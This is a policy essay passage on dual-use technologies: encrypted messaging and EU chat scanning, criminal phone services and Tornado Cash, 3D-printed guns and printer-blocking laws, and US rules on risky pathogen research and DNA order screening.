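An encryption tool that can't distinguish criminals from other users might still be able to check their messages for illegal content. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have let the authorities order even end-to-end encrypted services to search for illegal images. The usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. The mathematics of encryption stays the same, but the phone can report what its owner was about to send.

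For known images, the check compares a picture's digital fingerprint with a list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, regards this as effective and good for privacy. New images and grooming are much harder to detect. Suppose Europeans send a billion pictures a day, one in a million is illegal, and a detector catches 90% of the illegal ones but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would report about 900 illegal pictures a day and a million innocent ones. False positives inflate survey estimates of defensive gun use in the same way. Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes a September 2025 letter to EU governments in which more than 500 scientists warned of "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates".

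Even if the detector were perfect, it would still matter who controls the list of images it searches for. The phone compares pictures with whatever list it receives, and a government could add a political cartoon to it as easily as an image of abuse.

The EU has moved away from compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, but the matter is not settled. Its temporary legal basis for voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026. Child-protection groups called this an "alarming and irresponsible gap in child protection" in ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*. A new temporary law followed in July and lasts until April 2028. It exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Negotiators working on a permanent law had also provisionally excluded encrypted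 messages by late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

Then a leaked paper reopened the issue. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association fears that this would allow client-side scanning by companies that choose to do it. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a new letter of protest. The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December 2026, but Reuter thinks this is far from certain.

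### Phones for criminals

Some sellers of encryption have gone to prison. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold BlackBerry phones with the camera, microphone and GPS removed and PGP email installed, charging thousands of dollars for a subscription. It could erase a phone remotely after the police seized it. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, told undercover officers posing as drug traffickers that the company had made the phones for that kind of business. Ramos pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

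Sky Global, another Canadian phone company, is a less clear example. In 2021 American prosecutors charged its chief executive, Jean-François Eap, with knowingly helping drug traffickers, soon after European police began reading its users' messages. Eap denied wrongdoing and said the company existed to protect privacy.

Phantom Secure phones used much the same encryption that journalists and lawyers use, and nobody banned it. Ramos was convicted for helping particular criminals, and he would probably have been liable under the rule that protected gun makers when Mexico sued them. The case therefore refutes the claim that a toolmaker is never to blame, but not the narrower claim that the user is normally responsible for misuse.

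The FBI exploited the gap Phantom Secure left in the market by secretly running a rival phone service called ANOM, which sent the bureau a copy of every message. Criminals recommended it to one another, and about 12,000 devices went into use. Police had made more than 800 arrests by the time they revealed the operation in June 2021. The police had a second key to ANOM's messages, but it exposed only that service's customers and did not affect anyone else's encryption.

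### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is software for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. Payments in the currency Ether appear on a public ledger, so anyone who learns which account is yours can see what you have spent. Judge Don Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. TREA* how the software prevents this. A user pays a fixed sum, say 100 Ether, into a shared pool and receives a password. Later the user withdraws 100 Ether to a new account. If only one person has used the pool, the connection between the two accounts is obvious. If five people have paid in the same amount, a stranger guessing the connection will be right one time in five, and with thousands of users the guess will almost always be wrong.

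Honest users of Tornado Cash had good reasons for secrecy. One wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. But criminals used it too, including North Korean hackers laundering stolen money, and nearly a quarter of the funds sent to such mixing services in 2022 had links to money laundering. Unlike an encrypted message, which does nothing to hide anyone else's, every honest deposit in a mixer makes criminals' deposits harder to trace.

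In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove its pools. Two years later the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because the law let it block foreigners' "property" and software that no one could control could not be owned. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

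The ruling was narrower than supporters of the neutral tool argument might like. Willett called the government's concerns "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law. *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024), by lawyers at Money Laundering News, says that "invariably, people are involved in a technology", and prosecutors have pursued those people. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, and he appealed.

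Another developer, Roman Storm, stood trial in New York in 2025. The jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on money laundering and sanctions charges. On the first charge, prosecutors had dropped the allegation that the business lacked a licence and argued that Storm had helped to move money he knew was criminal. His lawyers have since cited the Supreme Court's decision that Cox, the internet provider, was not liable for its customers' piracy even though it knew about it. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in August that the judge had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, and that a retrial on the other two charges would begin on 26 April 2027.

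Cox may help Storm less than his lawyers hope, because it was a civil copyright case and Congress has written separate criminal laws about moving money. Prosecutors also say that he kept running the website through which most people reached the pools, and that he could have screened out stolen funds there. If they are right, he is closer to a service operator than to a programmer who published code and had no further role. Courts have more readily convicted operators. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a bitcoin mixing service.

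### Secrecy, power and harm

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, strongly supports encryption but rejects the idea that it is neutral. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), which he wrote after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, argues that cryptography is political because it "rearranges power" by determining who can do what and who can learn what. Rogaway also criticised colleagues for treating their field as a set of puzzles. Different designs give power to different people. In one scheme that cryptographers admire, a central authority issues everybody's private key and can therefore read everything, much as the government could have with Clipper.

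Rogaway seems right about this, so the value claim is weak here. Engineers design end-to-end encryption to keep messages confidential, and it does, which is enough to pass Kroes and van de Poel's test for embodying a value. But one can agree with Rogaway without sharing his politics. A police chief could accept that encryption takes power from the state and see that as its main fault.

The case for leaving encryption alone is that nearly all its uses are defensive. It protects every card payment and bank login without threatening anyone, whereas researchers have to count rare incidents to find out how often guns protect people. The main exception is ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key.

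Designers of encryption cannot offer a version that protects only legitimate users, and this is the largest difference from the pistol. But a messaging company can still let recipients report abusive messages, stop unknown adults from contacting children, or close accounts that send thousands of messages an hour, all without reading anyone's private conversations. The argument for leaving the tool alone therefore applies to the encryption itself, but not to the whole messaging service.

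Finally, most of the harm is indirect. An encrypted app adds to the harm of a kidnapping only if it stops the police from preventing the crime or catching the kidnapper. The police may still have an informant, the phone's location or a way to break into the device, which keeps h − s small. Images of child abuse are different, because sending one harms the child again and the app is the means of sending it. The argument for leaving encryption alone is weakest for these images, which helps explain why the EU's dispute is about them and not about kidnapping.

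## Printable guns: publishing the file instead of the weapon

The American government failed to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad partly because a program is only information, which people can copy for free. A gun is harder to spread because somebody has to manufacture, ship and sell it, and the authorities can step in at each stage. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, tried to bypass all three stages. His organisation, Defense Distributed, published free files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. People could make one on a 3D printer, which builds objects from thin layers of material.

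Within days the State Department told Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether he had exported a weapon without a licence. He complied, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies were soon circulating on file-sharing sites. Nobody knows how many downloaders printed a pistol, and many were probably just curious.

Wilson sued in 2015 together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and lost the early rounds. In 2018 the State Department settled, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish its files and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. A group of states led by Washington sued to stop the release, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked it. For the next few months Defense Distributed sold the files by post on memory sticks and cards. In 2020 the government moved gun files to the Commerce Department's export rules,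 which require a licence to put ready-to-print files on the open internet.

Wilson never presented the Liberator as neutral. He called himself an anarchist and named the pistol after a cheap single-shot gun that the United States made in the Second World War for resistance fighters in occupied countries. He wanted to show that governments could no longer decide who has a gun. Gun-rights advocates usually present the futility claim as a fact, but Wilson was trying to make it true. By Kroes and van de Poel's test, the Liberator embodies his politics to the extent that it actually frees people from gun laws.

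### Whether gun files are speech

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone there who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged both measures as censorship. Their complaint called the files "an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but also "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. Neither description fits the neutral tool argument well, because the first makes the files political and the second makes them something other than a tool.

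The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for New Jersey on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), accepts that the First Amendment can cover code, as other judges had held for Bernstein's and Junger's encryption programs. But it rejects the idea that all code is speech. Publishers have to show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas. Code that only makes a machine do something gets no protection.

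The judges in Junger's case had compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. Krause answered that playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach somebody to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

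Under this test, judges look at the technical nature of the code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. A file that goes straight into a printer would presumably have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than a drawing that engineers share and discuss. But the court never applied the test to the Liberator, because the complaint listed many types of file without explaining which of them could operate a printer or what ideas they conveyed. The lower court had invited the plaintiffs to add this information, and they had declined. Their Second Amendment claim failed because they did not allege that New Jersey's law had stopped anyone from printing a gun.

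Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier* presents the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict gun files. The plaintiffs, in the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026), blame "legal technicalities" and gaps in the record. The plaintiffs' account is more accurate about gun files, because the court left open whether the Constitution protects them. But the new test is more than a technicality, and it could help other publishers of code. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

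Even if a court treated gun files as speech, New Jersey might still win. In 2001 another appeals court held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the Court's docket, *No. 26-184* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, which the state filed on 25 November. By the start of December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

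### What a file leaves to its user

Someone who downloads a gun file still needs a printer, suitable plastic, some metal parts, ammunition, and enough skill and patience to make the gun work. They also have to be willing to risk firing it. When federal agents tested copies of the Liberator in 2013, one burst.

3D printers have become much easier to get. In *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), the head of a trade association says that the number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and that some now cost only a few hundred dollars. Many later gun designs combine a printed frame with ordinary factory-made metal parts. American law treats the frame as the gun, so it needs a serial number and a licensed dealer must run a background check on its buyer. Federal law regulates most of the other parts much less, so someone who prints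 a frame avoids the main legal check.

How much harm this adds depends on what the person would have used instead. In the United States the substitute is often a stolen gun or one bought from a trafficker, which is at least as deadly as a printed one and usually more reliable. For such a person, h − s in the formula for harm prevented is close to zero. In a country where criminals struggle to get guns, the substitute may be a knife, and Zimring's figures give an idea of how large the difference could be. The same file could therefore add little danger in Texas but a good deal in Japan, and whoever publishes it openly cannot easily control which countries it reaches.

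Even in the United States, some people have no easy substitute for a printed gun. A teenager or a person with a criminal record who does not know a trafficker may find a printer less intimidating than an illegal purchase. According to Lieb, police say the gun used to kill the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024 was probably printed.

### Kits, printed guns and recoveries

Police call a home-made gun with no serial number a ghost gun. Its bullets do no more damage than those of any other gun, but its misuse is harder to punish because investigators cannot use a serial number to find its first buyer.

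Until recently, kits were the main source of ghost guns. A kit contains the parts of a gun, including a nearly finished frame. For years companies sold kits online without background checks because the buyer had to complete the frame. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns for federal tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021, about 25,800 in 2022 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures include only guns that police recovered and reported. Police also got better at recognising and reporting ghost guns, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

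A federal rule that took effect in August 2022 made many gun kits subject to the same requirements as finished guns, including serial numbers, licensed sellers and background checks. Opponents argued that a box of parts is not a gun. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in Bondi v. VanDerStok in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch wrote that people name manufactured objects for their intended use even when they are unfinished, as when a shopper calls a flat-pack table a table. One kit in evidence had taken a novice 21 minutes to complete. Heyndels's reply to Pitt relies on a similar idea.

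The decision has limits. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid for every kit, so the Court had to find only that the law covers some of them. The rule also regulates sellers, so it does not affect a person who prints a frame at home for their own use instead of buying a kit.

Recoveries grew by about a third in 2022 but only about 7% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. The slowdown is consistent with the rule making kits harder to get while older ghost guns stayed in circulation. But a single year is weak evidence, and other things changed too, including state laws and lawsuits against kit makers.

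California has figures for a longer period. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports that the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025 and was 37% below its 2021 level. Gun homicides reported by the state's police fell by 19% in 2025, so ghost guns may have declined that year along with gun crime. The longer decline is more encouraging, since the state tightened its own rules on kits in 2022. To show that those rules caused it, researchers would need to know whether ghost guns also fell as a share of all the guns police recovered.

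None of these totals separates printed guns from kits. The usual evidence that printed guns are spreading is an Everytown report, which found that recoveries rose by 1,000%, or elevenfold, between 2020 and 2024. But the cities that supplied the data went from recovering a few dozen printed guns a year to a few hundred, compared with tens of thousands of ghost guns nationally. Some people who would once have bought a kit may be printing instead. If the rule on kits stops 60 of 100 buyers, but 20 of those 60 learn to print a frame, then p is 0.4 rather than 0.6. The rule still prevents harm, though a third less than its supporters would have expected.

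Politicians sometimes blur the distinction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes the legislator who introduced a printer bill, who cited a raid in Santa Rosa where police found three 3D printers and 167 guns. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, and printed guns normally have no serial number to remove, so most of the guns probably came from a factory.

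### Printers that refuse to print guns

Legislators in New York and California have tried to regulate the printers. The National Rifle Association gave Lieb the standard objection, that "these measures only restrict responsible Americans" who obey the law. That is a fair criticism of a law that only forbids people to print guns, but a printer that blocks gun printing works more like a geofence, because it also applies to people who would ignore the law.

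New York's law, signed in May 2026, covers 3D printers and machines that cut parts from solid material. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* describes software that would check every design before the machine starts and reject any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. A working group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue regulations until the group finds that it is.

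Earlier versions of California's bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have banned, from 2029, the sale of printers without blocking software and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. The legislature dropped the fixed date and the new crime before the governor signed the bill in September. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the ban takes effect only if ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state's Justice Department then has up to two years to write its own rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If ASTM has published no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking for one. If ASTM published just before that deadline, the ban might not start until the middle of 2032.

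Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, calls the law "effectively neutered" because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts. He gives the example of a hand drill, which looks rather like a pistol. If the software allows drills, he argues, designers will make guns that look like drills. He also expects that ASTM will never publish a standard.

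The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises a more basic problem. Most printers follow a list of simple commands, such as moving from one point to another while pushing out plastic, and have no record of what the finished object will be. The list for one plain rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. According to EFF, the small computers inside many printers could not turn the commands back into a shape and compare it with a library of guns. Manufacturers would have to either send each customer's designs to an outside server, which threatens privacy, or make the printer accept files only from their own approved software. The second option would leave customers dependent on the manufacturer and could leave them without a working printer if it went out of business.

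Physna, which sells software for searching shapes, disagrees that the task is too hard. One of its managers told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready to use. Researchers have also proposed ways to avoid interpreting the commands. *C3PO* (2018) suggests mounting three cameras inside a printer to recognise the object as it takes shape. The cameras would make every printer more expensive, and they would have to recognise a gun early enough to matter.

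Photocopiers offer a partial precedent. Many are built not to copy banknotes, which they can recognise because central banks print a distinctive pattern on them. Gun designers have no reason to mark their designs, and they can change a design until the software no longer recognises it. Only a few people need the skill to do this, because everyone else can download the result. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar point in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), comparing blocking to the copy protection on films and music, which is also meant to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one particular thing.

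Blocking software will also refuse some innocent objects. Since few print jobs are gun parts, false alarms could far outnumber correct refusals, as they could in scanning for illegal images. Wrongly refusing to print a pipe or toy does less harm than wrongly reporting a photograph, but it would soon frustrate people whose workshops depend on their printers. A manufacturer could reduce the errors by blocking only close copies of known gun files, but slightly altered guns would then be more likely to get through.

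Blocking might still have some effect despite these objections. The June version of California's bill would have set acceptable error rates and expressly ruled out requiring the software to catch every gun. A curious teenager with a new printer and a well-known file might well give up after a refusal, but a trafficker would not, and could use an older machine. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing printers will be exempt. So p would be small at first and might grow as old printers wore out, provided the software kept up with new designs. It is doubtful whether this is worth the expense and inconvenience to everyone else who owns a printer. Even the head of the 3D printing trade association, which supports both states' measures, told Lieb that blocking is "not going to work".

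### Control after publication

Once other people had copied the Liberator files, neither Wilson nor the State Department could recall them. A pistol maker that finds a dangerous flaw can change next year's model, but neither the publisher of a gun file nor a developer that releases an AI model's weights can change the copies on strangers' computers.

Governments can still influence the publisher. California already allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun-making code to unlicensed residents. Defense Distributed's website now screens visitors and refuses files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, and to anyone outside the United States. A determined person can get the Liberator elsewhere, so the claim that restrictions are futile is nearly right about that file. But a law against distribution can discourage people from publishing new and better designs,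 and anyone who uses a copy from an anonymous source has to trust that the printed gun will not burst.

The blocking laws create an exception to such controls, because software cannot recognise gun files unless its developers have examples. New York may therefore build its own library of printable guns and share it with printer manufacturers, subject to safeguards against leaks. California exempts people from liability if they distribute gun files only to develop and test blocking software.

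The physical parts are easier to control than the file, because every gun needs its own set and the police can seize them. Ammunition is the clearest example, since a hobbyist's printer cannot make it. Controlling an item disrupts more lawful activity when people also use it for other things. A gun barrel has almost no other use, while a spool of printer plastic can become a toy, a bracket or a dishwasher part. San Diego County has nevertheless sued Polymaker, which makes this plastic. According to *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026), the suit concerns the company's marketing ties to printed guns. The county is therefore relying on how Polymaker promoted its plastic, much as the Sandy Hook families relied on how Remington advertised its rifle.

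## Biology: research and materials that serve both cure and attack

A virus's genome differs from the virus much as a gun file differs from a gun. Scientists can store the genome as text and copy it as easily as the Liberator files, but somebody has to obtain the physical virus before they can study or misuse it. Governments control both the information and the material to some extent. They also accept much of the neutral tool argument, since the treaty that bans biological weapons does not treat any microbe as a weapon in itself.

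### Purpose and quantity

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Article I, reproduced in *Biological Weapons* by the UN disarmament office UNRCPD, forbids countries to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention uses this test, which arms-control lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, traces the test to a draft treaty that Britain presented in 1969.

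Botulinum toxin shows how the test works. It is one of the most poisonous substances known, and doctors inject minute amounts of it to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. A clinic with a few vials has an obvious peaceful reason for them, but a defence ministry that kept several kilograms and could not explain why would be breaking the treaty, even if it never used any. The criterion also covers organisms that nobody has discovered or made yet, which a list could not do.

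The Biological Weapons Convention is consistent with the argument that people's purposes make the difference. But a country violates it as soon as it acquires an agent it has no peaceful use for, even if no attack follows.

A purpose is hard to see from outside, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

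Individuals who misuse biological materials are also hard to detect. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, he had his anthrax for vaccine research, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. American law now requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to register, and the FBI vets the people who handle those agents, though vetting can miss somebody like Ivins.

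### The bird flu papers

By the end of 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of the roughly 580 people known to have caught it. Almost all had caught it from birds, because the virus hardly ever spread between people. Two teams with American government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his results to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

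The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should print the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. It had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers back. Flu researchers also agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year, until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

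In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, and Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had understood. The board had also heard more about how the findings might help public health laboratories, which could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and might get early warning of a pandemic.

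There was also a practical reason. The original plan was to share the missing details only with scientists who had a good reason to see them, but nobody had found a workable way to do it. A World Health Organization meeting had already concluded that this would be impractical because so many laboratories would want the details. This is a fairly convincing form of the futility claim, since a secret that hundreds of people know does not usually last.

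Opponents of publication thought the early warning was less useful than it sounded, because it would work only if laboratories quickly tested samples in the countries where people were catching bird flu, and many of those countries could not do this. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers of the March meeting had chosen speakers who would favour publishing. Opponents also pointed out that the journals could print the details later if withholding them proved too cautious, but could not make them secret again after printing them.

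The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript, much as the United States had once required one for encryption software. Fouchier applied under protest and got one.

The argument then moved from the papers to the experiments themselves, because a virus can escape by accident. The neutral tool argument has little to offer here. A technician who catches a virus at work has not misused it, so there is nobody to punish, and the next person infected is just as ill. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk roughly as follows:

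expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths in a pandemic

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that research creating potentially pandemic flu viruses carried an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did it. Ron Fouchier replied that, with his own laboratory's precautions, an infection would spread to someone else less than once in tens of billions of years, which is longer than the age of the universe. Both estimates depend on numbers that nobody can measure well. Fouchier's is harder to believe because it leaves little room for mistakes in the calculation or for people who do not follow the procedures.

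### Horsepox and marginal risk

In January 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported that it had made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA bought from a company. Horsepox is not a great danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination wiped out by 1980 and which officially survives in only two laboratories. The team worked with a drug company that wanted a safer smallpox vaccine.

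Critics said the paper gave useful knowledge to anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox. Defenders answered that this knowledge was already available, since other scientists had synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and experts expected larger viruses to follow. The two sides were arguing about marginal risk, the harm a publication makes possible beyond what people could already do. Disputes over AI models often depend on the same comparison.

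The defenders were probably right that the paper revealed no new principle. But a reader learns more from seeing how a skilled team did something than from knowing it should be possible. The critics also had a good point about the benefits, because companies had already developed a safer smallpox vaccine by other means. A committee at the journal PLOS ONE reviewed the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

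It is reasonable to ask about a paper's marginal risk, but the answer can mislead when many small steps add up. Suppose ten papers each reduce the remaining difficulty of a dangerous project by 10%. An editor who looks only at the latest paper could fairly say each time that it changes little, but after all ten, the project is about a third as hard as at the start (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

American rules on risky research would not have applied to the horsepox work, because the American government had not paid for it and horsepox was not on their list of 15 agents and toxins.

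### From review to prohibition

Those rules grew out of a 2004 report by a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed beforehand, including attempts to make a vaccine ineffective or a microbe more contagious. It left oversight largely to scientists themselves and proposed the advisory board that later considered the bird flu papers. Policies in 2012 and 2014 required reviews of federally funded work that involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of result.

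In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Government laboratories had just had several accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Officials soon exempted several projects, including work on infecting mice with MERS so that scientists could test treatments.

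The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund. Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the principles were reasonable but that the department could strengthen its review process. Only a few projects went through the review in the following years.

The 2017 rules applied only to viruses that were likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that critics wanted oversight of a broader set of viruses because the coronavirus had done so much damage while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infected. The advisory board proposed wider rules in January 2023, and in May 2024 the government adopted a policy that would send more experiments to special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that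 the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told officials to write a stricter policy within months. In September, Reason magazine complained that the deadlines had passed with no new policy, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, still seemed to be paying for risky virology.

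The replacement finally appeared in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and covers experiments based on what they might produce. It names seven outcomes, most of them similar to those in the Fink report, such as making an agent more harmful or transmissible, or bringing back an extinct one. The main change is that the new policy bans funding for such experiments if they could do serious damage to society, whereas Fink's committee wanted someone to review them. The policy also bans funding for mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

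An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for further life sciences funding for up to five years. A scientist who fails to recognise and report a forbidden result can face the same penalties. Gun makers are in nearly the opposite position after the Mexico case, because they may be safer if they never find out which dealers supply traffickers.

The policy still has two large gaps. It does not bind laboratories that receive no federal money, because that would take a new law. It also does not generally prohibit work done purely on computers, including the design of new biological agents. Some AI developers try to limit that risk themselves by removing hazardous biology from their training data.

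The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up an independent review body. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline either passed in mid-November 2026 or falls in mid-January 2027.

### What the controls may cost

The two deadlines are a small part of a wider complaint that the policy is vague. The policy forbids funding for research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes. The government may fund research that could only "potentially" lead to one, after the review body confirms that it is not in the forbidden group. ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, calls the distinction ambiguous.

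A scientist testing a new tuberculosis drug, for example, may want to know how soon the bacteria become resistant to it. Resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes, so whether the work is forbidden depends on how likely resistance is and whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences". Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about both. With five years of funding at stake, a university might tell the scientist to study something else.

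Some evidence suggests that US restrictions on high-risk pathogen research are too broad. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

Some of the critics accept regulation. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls since the bird flu dispute, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy. She thinks the 2026 policy is meant to discourage research on infectious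 diseases in general.

Gronvall also joined virologists in objecting to the advisory board's 2023 proposals. Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues (2024) argued that the rules would be unworkable, make no one safer and slow pandemic preparation. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM officer more constructively suggested spending money on safer facilities and better training rather than prohibiting the research.

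Officials answer that the policy does not forbid developing vaccines and other essential medical products. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic research either. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can predict which basic research will lead to a vaccine.

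Openness has helped defenders in biology. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna finalised the design of its vaccine two days later. Testing and approval took another eleven months, during which more than a million people died of the disease. The claim that openness helps defenders holds for information that helps doctors respond to a disease that is already spreading, but it is weaker for research that creates a new danger, because the danger may arrive long before the remedy.

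Neither side has figures like Zimring's on knives and guns, because the worst biological attacks and accidents have not happened. Suppose that 100 people want to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that kills a million people, which is an average of 100 deaths each. If a control stops 10 of them, and each of those 10 kills 5 people with an ordinary weapon instead, the control prevents 10 × (100 − 5) = 950 expected deaths. But the chance that any of the 100 would have succeeded is only about 1%, so the control would almost certainly look useless afterwards.

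This reasoning supports acting before any misuse, but it can also justify nearly any restriction if the imagined death toll is large enough. A fair calculation has to include the deaths from ordinary diseases that the research it blocks might have prevented, and that number is uncertain too.

### Checking orders for DNA

Funding rules affect scientists but not would-be attackers who work without grants, so governments and companies also try to control the supply of synthetic DNA. Biologists order it from specialised companies for harmless work such as developing cancer drugs and improving crops. Before making the DNA, a supplier can compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

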